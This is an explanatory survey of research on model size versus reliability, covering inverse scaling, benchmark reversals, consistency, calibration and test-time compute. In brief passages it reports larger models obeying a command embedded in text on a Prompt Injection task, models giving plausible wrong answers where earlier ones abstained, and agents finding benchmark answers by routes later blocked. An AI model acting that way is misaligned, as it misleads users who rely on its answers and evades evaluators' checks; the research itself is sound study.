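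Every model tested this way preferred the incorrect version every time, whatever its size. The preference grew stronger with size in OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, which had trained mainly on ordinary text. It stayed mostly flat in CodeGen, a family trained on code, and showed no clear trend in Google's FLAN-T5. The larger GPT-3 and OPT models were therefore more confident in the same wrong answers, but no smaller model in any family solved anything that a larger one failed. These trends are uncertain because most families had only a handful of sizes.

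Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to early chat models and asked them to pick one. Anthropic's two Claude models chose correctly 10–18% of the time, with the larger one ahead, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. All four scored far below the 50% expected from random picking, which shows how strongly the usual meaning of a function name can override an explicit instruction.

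### Curves that turn upward

Accuracy that falls with model size over one range may rise over the next. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As size increased, accuracy fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, fell throughout on four and rose throughout on one. The table also includes McKenzie and colleagues' later results for GPT-4.

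| Task | Proposed cause | PaLM, 1B to 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Memorized text | Falls, then rises | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Memorized text | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Redefine | Memorized text | Falls | Not reported |
| Prompt Injection | Memorized text | Falls | Not reported |
| Modus Tollens | Imitation | Falls, then rises | Near perfect |
| NeQA | Distractor | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
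| Sig Figs | Distractor | Falls, then rises | Not reported |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor | Falls | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor | Falls | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Rises | Near perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and the largest models can ignore it. They didn't test this explanation. It also fits tasks with a distractor better than tasks where memorized text interferes, because larger models memorize more of their training text. Consistent with this, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

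A trend can also reverse from improvement to decline, as it did on the Prompt Injection task. The model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves, without obeying the command. In most model families, performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute and then declined, because larger models began to follow the command. Performance is measured by loss on this task, so growing confidence can also account for some of the decline.

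Even when accuracy recovers with size, the largest model may not be the best. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. Changing the prompt helped more. With one solved example in the prompt, accuracy on the four tasks where it had fallen with size either stayed flat or recovered. When Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to the example, leading the models to reason before answering, accuracy rose with size on four tasks and was almost perfect at every size on Modus Tollens. But the researchers wrote that reasoning by hand for each task, so it also showed the models how to avoid the trap.

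GPT-4, from 2023, is the newest model in these three studies, so they are weak evidence about current ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in 2026, still uses Hindsight Neglect to explain inverse scaling, though GPT-4 had already scored 100% on it. Reasoning models probably avoid many of the errors that written reasoning helped PaLM avoid. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

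### Reversals on ordinary benchmarks

Entrants designed the contest's tasks to trip models up. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for reversals on standard tests by running 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The benchmarks were GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, the science and mathematics part of MMLU (MMLU-STEM), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and ARC-Easy (school science questions). Hakim compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with that of large ones (70 billion or more) on each problem.

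Large models led by more than five points on 715 problems (48.1%). Small models did so on 115 (7.7%), with an average lead of 28.4 points. On the rest, the groups were close or nearly every model got the same result.

Hakim attributes these exceptions to large models writing too much and introducing errors as they elaborate. To test this, he ran three small and four large models on the 115 problems with the ordinary prompt, with one that asked for a brief answer, and with one that asked for the answer alone. Asking for a brief answer raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%. The effect varied a great deal between benchmarks.

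| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| All | 115 | 44.2 | 14.8 |

The smaller models' lead reversed on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, shrank on two other benchmarks and grew slightly on BoolQ. Hakim concludes that large models have superior abilities that standard prompts hide. But the two reversals rest on very few problems. A lead of 7.7 points on 13 problems amounts to one problem, and a lead of 15.9 points on 11 problems amounts to less than two.

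#### Regression to the mean

A more serious difficulty is that Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models did badly on them with the ordinary prompt, and then used that same prompt as the control. A model can fail a problem partly through bad luck, because the wording happens to mislead it when a slightly different wording would not. Scores chosen for being unusually low tend to rise on a second measurement (regression to the mean).

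Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, independently for each wording of the prompt. With the first wording, it fails about 200 problems. With a second wording that is no better, it solves about 160 of those 200, so its accuracy on the selected problems rises from 0% to 80%. The effect is smaller with real problems because they differ in difficulty, but it doesn't disappear.

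Rerunning the control would not reveal this. Hakim used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same model with the same prompt should give the same answer, even if that answer was wrong by chance. Only a new prompt could change the answer, and every new prompt in this experiment also asked for a shorter one. The answer-only prompt also raised the large models' accuracy, to 61.7%, as either explanation would predict.

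Hakim argues that if verbosity were incidental, the brief prompt would have changed both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. But regression to the mean would also produce a difference. He selected problems on which large models did unusually badly and small models unusually well, so a new prompt should raise the large models' scores and lower the small models', as the brief prompt did.

Luck may also account for some of the 7.7%. Hakim's text mentions 11 large models, but his list includes only four with at least 70 billion parameters, all versions of Llama 3. Suppose large models each had an 85% chance of solving a certain problem, independently, and small models averaged 75%. With four large models, two or more would fail on about 11% of such problems, which would then look like inverse scaling. With 11 large models, the figure would be about 7%. Many of the 1,485 problems were too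 easy or too hard for this to happen, so the calculation doesn't show that all 115 reversals are due to luck. The study doesn't provide a way to tell how many are. Its significance tests don't help, because they compare the groups on problems selected for a difference between them.

#### Answer format and the choice of models

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the brief prompts changed the requested answer format as well as the length. The ordinary prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:" and never asked for a letter, while the brief prompt asked for the letter and a one-sentence explanation. Hakim's scoring program looked for a letter and marked the response wrong if it couldn't find an answer, so a large model that explained the right answer without giving its letter would lose the point. He checked 200 random responses and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly. But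 he selected problems on which large models failed, so any unreadable answers from large models would be more common among those problems than in a random sample.

The results on BoolQ fit this explanation. BoolQ's ordinary prompt already included the instruction to answer with only "Yes" or "No", so the brief prompt made the format no clearer, and the gap didn't shrink. Hakim's explanation is that elaboration helps on BoolQ because models must combine information from several sentences, but his measurements of length make that harder to accept. BoolQ was the only benchmark where response length differed significantly between the selected problems and ordinary ones, yet it was also the only one where brevity failed to narrow the gap. On ARC-Easy, which had the widest gap and a very large improvement, length didn't differ significantly. Format explains the GSM8K results less easily, since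 its answers are numbers, although a 512-token limit could have cut off some long solutions.

The prompt experiment also departs from the study's definition of a large model. Two of its four large models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-67B, have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so they would not have counted as large when Hakim selected the problems. He acknowledges that he chose the large models partly because they showed stronger signs of overthinking, and he describes the reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Choosing models for their low scores adds a second source of regression to the mean.

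Researchers could settle whether brevity itself helps by writing several new prompts that ask for the answer in the same format as the brief prompts but set no limit on length, then running both kinds on the selected problems with every large model. The brief prompts should score higher if brevity helps, and about the same as the new ones if the improvement came from new wording or a clearer format. Researchers could also run the brief prompts on all 1,485 problems, which would remove the selection and show whether brevity helps large models overall. Until someone runs one of these tests, verbosity is a plausible cause of some reversals, but the 26-point improvement does not measure its effect.

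### More parameters than the data can use

Inverse scaling can also arise in training when a model has far too many parameters for its data. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* by training networks from scratch on knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each linking two entities by a relation, such as "A is B's father". Some facts follow from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers generated graphs from rules like this one, held back some of the implied facts, and tested whether a trained network could complete them by picking the missing entity from ten options. They call this implicit reasoning because the network answers without a chain of thought.

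The main experiments replaced the names of entities and relations with random numbers, so a network could learn only from the structure of the graph. With long training, larger networks fitted the training facts better, but loss on the missing facts fell with size only up to a point, then rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting. A network with excess capacity can keep lowering its training loss by memorizing individual facts, which eventually worsens its predictions about the missing ones.

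Larger networks do worse only when they are trained for too long. If the researchers stopped training each network at its best point, larger ones could match the best result. Wang and colleagues therefore define the optimal size as the smallest one that reaches the best achievable loss, and they do not claim that every larger network must do worse. This agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, in which increasing size eventually brings almost no improvement.

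The optimal size depends on how complicated the graph is to search. Wang and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call graph search entropy:

H(G) = N_e × (log λ + H_r)

N_e is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of which entities are linked. It describes how quickly the number of possible paths multiplies with each step. H_r is the average uncertainty about which relation the next step will follow. Across the synthetic graphs, the optimal size rose roughly linearly with this entropy (R² = 0.85), at about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The line also came close to the optimal size for FB15K-237, a real knowledge graph of about 310,000 facts. Earlier work estimated that models can memorize about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Wang and colleagues think reasoning over facts is much harder than storing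 them, though they note the two figures measure different kinds of information.

The harm from extra parameters probably doesn't carry over to ordinary pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 facts, usually for 10,000 steps, which would cover a graph the size of FB15K-237 about 33 times. Language models generally see most of their training text far fewer times, and developers can monitor the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. Developers also tend to add data as they add parameters, whereas the researchers kept the graph fixed as the networks grew. When the researchers increased the number of facts, the optimal network size increased too.

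Real text also has meaningful names, so learning about one entity can help with similar ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the FB15K-237 experiment with facts written as English sentences and found the same general pattern with more noise. They expect natural text to need no more parameters than their line predicts, and suggest estimating the knowledge graph behind a real corpus to work out how large a model needs to be. They didn't try this, so nobody can yet use the result to say that a particular commercial model is too large. The practical risk is greatest for someone who trains a large model repeatedly on a small, narrow set of facts.

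### Code that only the smaller model gets right

In programming, too, smaller models sometimes solve individual problems that larger ones fail. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, compared three pairs of models on four sets of Python problems, using tests to check whether each program worked. They examined the 174 cases in which one model of a pair succeeded and the other failed. The larger model succeeded in 117 of these and the smaller one in 57, or about a third.

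| Pair | Only the larger model succeeded | Only the smaller model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 | 46 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B and 7B | 50 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480B and 30B | 21 | 20 |

That third is a share of the split cases only, which Jin and colleagues put at 7.5% of all their evaluations. The smaller model was therefore the only one to succeed about 2.5% of the time. The OpenAI pair is weaker evidence about the effect of size than the Qwen pairs, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models and GPT-5 is much newer than GPT-3.5. The Qwen pairs are closer to a controlled comparison. In the Qwen3 pair, the larger model had no real advantage on the split cases, despite having 16 times the total parameters and nearly 12 times the active ones.

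Jin and colleagues suggest that very large models over-interpret instructions and add needless refinements. In one case, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote a more sophisticated program than the 7-billion one, but the program crashed because it did not import the mathematics library it used. Their numbers are too small to show that this is a general tendency. Each combination of model pair and problem set has between 9 and 35 split cases. In the combination most favourable to a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wins nine cases and the 480-billion one wins five. If the two models were equally good on these cases, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

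The models also didn't plan these solutions themselves, because GPT-5-Mini wrote a structured plan for each problem and both models in a pair received it. This fairly tests how well each model turns a plan into code, but it leaves out planning, where a larger model might have the greatest advantage. When only the smaller model solved a problem, the cause could be a real weakness in the larger model, a plan that suited the larger model badly, or an unlucky attempt. Repeated attempts with and without the plan would help distinguish these causes.

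## Consistency, abstention and confident errors

Average accuracy measures how many items a model gets right, but not which ones, or whether it would get the same ones right if tested again. Someone deciding when to trust the model needs to know both, and also whether it gives any warning before it fails.

### Two models that score 80%

Two models can both score 80% every time they take the same 100-item test and still differ in consistency. One might always fail the same 20 items, while the other fails a random 20 on each run and so has an 80% chance of getting any given item right.

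| | Same 20 failures | Random 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Items with the same result on two runs | 100% | 68% |
| Items right on all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Items right on at least one of five runs | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Items right by majority vote of five runs | 80% | 94% |
| Consistency score | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The consistency score comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each item it is

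(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds, and the scores are then averaged over all items. An item scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Which model is better depends on the use. Once users have found the 20 items that the first model can't do, they can send that kind of item to a person. They can't make such a list for the second model, but asking it several times and taking the majority answer helps a great deal. Repetition doesn't help with the first model, or when a model's output is an action that can't be undone.

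A single run can't show how consistent a model is. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran twelve language models three times each as tools for medical assessment, and several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. It also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which 83% of single-run leaderboards ordered at least one pair of models differently from a majority of three runs.

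### Rewording, abstention and difficulty

Tests of consistency over repeated runs use the same prompt each time. A model is stable under rewording if it does equally well when the same questions are worded differently. Changing an answer because the user objects is a separate problem. Rabanser and colleagues measure stability as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can miss instability, because a model that fails 20 of the original items and a different 20 after paraphrasing still scores 1.

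Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while another gets 60 right, 10 wrong and declines 30. The first has higher accuracy, but 30% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 14% for the second. Most leaderboards would rank the first model higher because they score an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

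People are also more likely to catch a model's errors on tasks they expect to be hard, because they tend to check those answers and trust answers to easy questions. A model that fails only on hard tasks is therefore fairly safe to use. A model that can solve a difficult physics problem and then get a simple sum wrong is harder to supervise, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

### The 2024 study in *Nature*

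Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied rewording, abstention and difficulty together in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research collaboration BigScience. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming given information, such as reformatting data. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant and compared the results with how difficult people found the questions.

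Early models often avoided answering questions. Later models did so much less often, and GPT-4 almost never did, but many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. Accuracy rose overall, and the models did better on items that people found easy. But they still made errors on those items, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. People who were asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones.

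The paper's title attributes lower reliability to two changes. "Larger" refers to more parameters, data and computation, and "more instructable" to post-training, including fine-tuning and human feedback. Both changes came with more correct answers and more stability when questions were reworded. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly was largest between raw models and their post-trained versions. LLaMA 2 and BLOOM come in both forms at the same sizes, so size can't explain the difference in those families. Human feedback can't be the whole explanation either, because BLOOM's post-trained versions learned from example tasks and not from people's ratings of their answers. The GPT family only partly separates the effects of size and post-training. Its four raw GPT-3 models differ in size without any post-training, and the post-trained text-davinci models are on the same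 scale as the largest of them, at 175 billion parameters. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, so nobody can say how much of its behaviour comes from size and how much from training.

It is also doubtful that the early models' avoidance reflected caution. Much of what was counted as avoidance was text that couldn't be read as an answer, which is common in models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. Rambling text is less likely to mislead anyone than a neat wrong answer, but it isn't the result of a model recognising the limits of its knowledge.

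Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) raised other objections. Andreas Kaltenbrunner noted that tasks such as anagrams are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for such tasks. Josep Curto pointed out that the human participants were not experts. Pablo Haya objected that the paper's models were out of date by publication, since *Nature* had received it in June 2023. He tried some of the paper's example prompts on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

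Zhou and colleagues published dozens of failures by newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but described them as anecdotal. These examples and Haya's informal trial cannot show how often such failures occur. Schellaert nonetheless concluded, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that user supervision is not the solution because people rely too much on models. The study supports that worry for models from 2023 but is weak evidence about current ones.

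### Bias and variance

Counting wrong answers doesn't show whether a model keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of error with a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer over many runs and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

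If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the two models that score 80% both have an average squared error of 0.20. For the model with fixed failures, all of this error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. The random model averages 0.8 on each item, so its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU they varied the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in the answer.

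Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the samples for each GPQA question at their median length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Splitting SWE-bench samples by number of actions gave a similar result. Errors that compound from step to step would produce this pattern, but so would a model that writes more after its reasoning has gone wrong, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

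#### What changes with size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, which they grouped by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell more slowly on harder questions.

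Larger models could still be more consistent on hard questions, because incoherence is variance as a share of squared bias plus variance, and that share can rise while both quantities fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. Incoherence rises from 50% to 67% even though variance halves. The Qwen3 result means that as models get larger, their systematic errors on hard questions fall faster than their random ones.

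The Qwen3 comparison comes closest to isolating size in real language models because the family shares an architecture, but it doesn't rule out differences in training. Incoherence also depended less on model size than on reasoning length. When the researchers grouped GPQA questions by reasoning length, incoherence was nearly the same at every Qwen3 size. The commercial models can't be used to test the effect of size because their sizes are undisclosed.

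The effect of size is easier to isolate in the small networks trained for the study, which learned to imitate an algorithm that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias again fell much faster than their variance. This is good evidence about following a long numerical procedure, but the task has little in common with ordinary reasoning problems.

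Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. On GPQA, averaging E answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If large models' remaining errors on hard questions are mostly random, repeated sampling should help reduce them where it is feasible.

### Reliability and accuracy in AI agents

Agents, which use tools to carry out a task, give inconsistency more room to cause trouble. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each one five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

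- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- **Robustness:** whether accuracy survives tool failures, changes of data format and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability.

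Part of that contrast comes from the scales. An agent that states 50% confidence on every task scores 0.75 for predictability with no information about its own performance, and no agent scored below 0.84 for robustness. When weak agents score this high, there is little room to show improvement. The individual measures are more informative than the overall score.

#### Consistent failure

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, and there are simpler explanations.

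An agent can be consistent by failing every time. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, four agents share the top outcome consistency of 0.84. Three of them have accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%, and the fourth has the lowest accuracy of all, 12.9%. Under the formula, the lowest consistency that fourth agent could get is (2 × 0.129 − 1)², or 0.55, which would happen if its successes were spread evenly over all the tasks, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1.

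Randomness settings may also differ between the groups. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models ran at their default settings because users can't change their temperature. If the larger models were more often reasoning models, this could explain some of their extra variation.

Five runs are also few for this measure. With K runs, random variation adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score, so the random 80% model would score about 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36. The study's earlier preprint had a more serious error in its formula, which gave a score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. The final version corrects the formula and blocks several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, so the preprint's figures should not be used.

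Consistency also depends heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, with 62.8% accuracy, and 0.84 on the other benchmark, with 79.5% accuracy. A single consistency figure for the model would hide most of that difference.

None of these results isolates the effect of size. The developers don't disclose parameter counts for these models, which also differ in age and training. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for size, training data and the software around the model.

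#### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They sorted the answers into bands of similar confidence, took the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and subtracted it from 1 to get a calibration score. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude family, and Rabanser and colleagues report that it generally improves with model size.

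An agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. An agent that always states 80% confidence would score 0.37 for calibration at 16.7% accuracy and a perfect 1.00 at 80% accuracy. The least accurate agent in the study scored 0.36, so some of the improvement may come from accuracy rising toward a stated confidence that was already high.

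For abstention, the more useful measure is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. An agent with good discrimination can raise its accuracy on the rest of its tasks by declining those it is least confident about or passing them to a person. For all but two models on τ-bench (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7), setting aside the least confident answers helped about as much as setting aside answers at random.

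Greater accuracy didn't reliably bring better discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. On GAIA, an agent with 33.2% accuracy scored 0.80 for discrimination, while the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, scored only 0.57. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most accurate agent scored 0.54, tied for the lowest of the 15, so its confidence gave users almost no help in identifying the tasks it had failed.

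## How training and test-time compute let smaller models catch up

A small model can beat a larger one on a reasoning test if its developer trains it better or lets it compute for longer on each question. The main methods are distillation, reinforcement learning and extra test-time compute. Developers can apply all of them to larger models too, so the outcome of a comparison depends heavily on which model received them.

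### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher solves a large set of problems, writing out its chain of thought. Developers usually throw out the solutions that end in a wrong answer, then fine-tune the student on the rest. The fine-tuning works much like pretraining, with the teacher's solutions as the text. With enough examples, the student starts to break new problems into steps and check partial results the way the teacher does.

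The R1-Distill models, which Laber and colleagues tested on addition and bracket strings, were trained this way. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 800,000 solutions from R1. Liu and colleagues compared it with other models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME24, a set of 30 harder problems from a 2024 American contest. Every model in this table wrote a single chain of thought per problem.

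| Model | Parameters | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7B | 79.8 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 405B | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 671B | 97.3 | 79.8 |

The student closed about three-quarters of the gap between an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and R1 on both tests. It also easily beat a conventional model 58 times its size. Specialising in mathematics doesn't explain the gains, because Qwen's own mathematics model did little better than its general one.

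However, someone still has to train the large teacher, and larger students still do better than smaller ones taught by the same teacher. According to the curves Laber and colleagues fitted, the 70-billion-parameter student could add up lists 14 times as long as the 1.5-billion-parameter student could.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, but it needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the program marks each one. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Over many problems, this strengthens the ways of reasoning that tend to lead to correct answers.

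*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) builds a checkable task from logic puzzles instead of the usual mathematics or programming problems. Each puzzle describes some trains by the colour, length and other features of their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car", and write it as a short program. A checker runs the program on every train and reports whether the code is valid, whether the rule sorts all the trains correctly, and what share it sorts correctly. A developer can use that share as a partial reward.

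Partial rewards matter most for weak models, which otherwise learn nothing from problems they never solve. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another, so it gets no signal when every attempt earns the same reward. If a model makes eight attempts with a 1% chance of success on each, there is only an 8% chance that some succeed and others fail. With a 30% chance of success on each, that rises to 94%. A small model may therefore need easier problems or some distillation before reinforcement learning can improve it much.

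Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose a reasoning style for each problem, such as plain step-by-step work or trying options and backtracking. The model was rewarded for correct answers and penalized for the tokens it used. It averaged 58.8% over five tests, compared with 54.0% for the best single style and 53.3% for a version fine-tuned to imitate good choices. Much of the gain came from Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Accuracy there was 34.4%, ten points above the best single style.

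Distillation looks much stronger than reinforcement learning in Liu and colleagues' results, but the amount of training differed greatly. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly with reinforcement learning scored between 77% and 83% on MATH-500 and between 27% and 33% on AIME24, far below the distilled model. Two of the three came from a project that used only 8,000 examples, while the distilled model was trained on 800,000. The distilled model also benefits indirectly from reinforcement learning, which gave R1 much of its reasoning ability.

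### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Test-time compute is applied after training. The model can write one long chain of thought, in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again if necessary, or it can answer the same question many times independently. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so ten answers from a 7-billion-parameter model take roughly as much computation as one answer of the same length from a 70-billion-parameter model.

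Repeated sampling looks powerful when one correct answer is enough. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time fails all ten independent tries with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it produces at least one correct answer about 97% of the time. This calculation requires a 30% chance of success on the problem itself, so it doesn't apply to a model that scores 30% on a test because it always fails the same 70% of the problems.

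A system that samples many answers also has to pick out the correct one. The simplest method is a majority vote. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, more samples make the vote more reliable. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy. With 100 samples, the right answer would win the vote only about 10% of the time, even though at least one sample is almost certain to be correct.

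The alternative is a verifier, a model that scores each candidate solution. An outcome verifier scores finished solutions, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A process verifier scores each step, so the system can drop a bad line of reasoning early and use its remaining samples on better ones.

The choice between longer reasoning and more samples depends on whether the user needs to save tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared the two on MATH-500 with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning gave more accuracy per token than voting among samples, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because a computer can generate many samples at once.

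### Trading training compute for test-time compute

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether the compute normally used to make a model larger would improve it more at test time. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times as large on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The larger model gave one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step.

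Snell and colleagues used two methods with the smaller model. In the first, they fine-tuned it to revise its answers in sequence, and a verifier picked the best answer. In the second, the model searched for a solution with the help of a process verifier. To train that verifier without human labels, they had the model finish a solution many times from each step and counted how often it reached the right answer. They had first tried a verifier trained on solutions that GPT-4 wrote and humans labelled, but PaLM 2 could easily produce wrong solutions that this verifier scored highly.

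#### The compute-matching rule

To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues gave both sides the same total compute, including pretraining. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes about two, so a model M times as large costs M times as much on both counts. If a developer builds the smaller model instead, the saving can pay for more computation per question. The smaller model can then use

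M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

times its ordinary test-time compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its working life divided by the number it saw in pretraining. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. For M = 14, they give these budgets:

| R | Test-time compute for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

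When few people use a model, training it takes much more compute than running it. Training a smaller model instead frees enough compute for hundreds of samples per question. When a model is heavily used, most of the compute goes to running it, so the smaller model gets little more than the 14 samples per question that its size alone would allow.

#### Easy and hard problems

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 tries. The smaller model generally did better than the larger one on the three easiest levels and sometimes the fourth, especially when R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest problems, and its advantage extended to easier ones as R rose. Extra test-time compute barely helped on the hardest level. This fits the sampling arithmetic, since a model that almost never solves a problem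 gains little from trying again.

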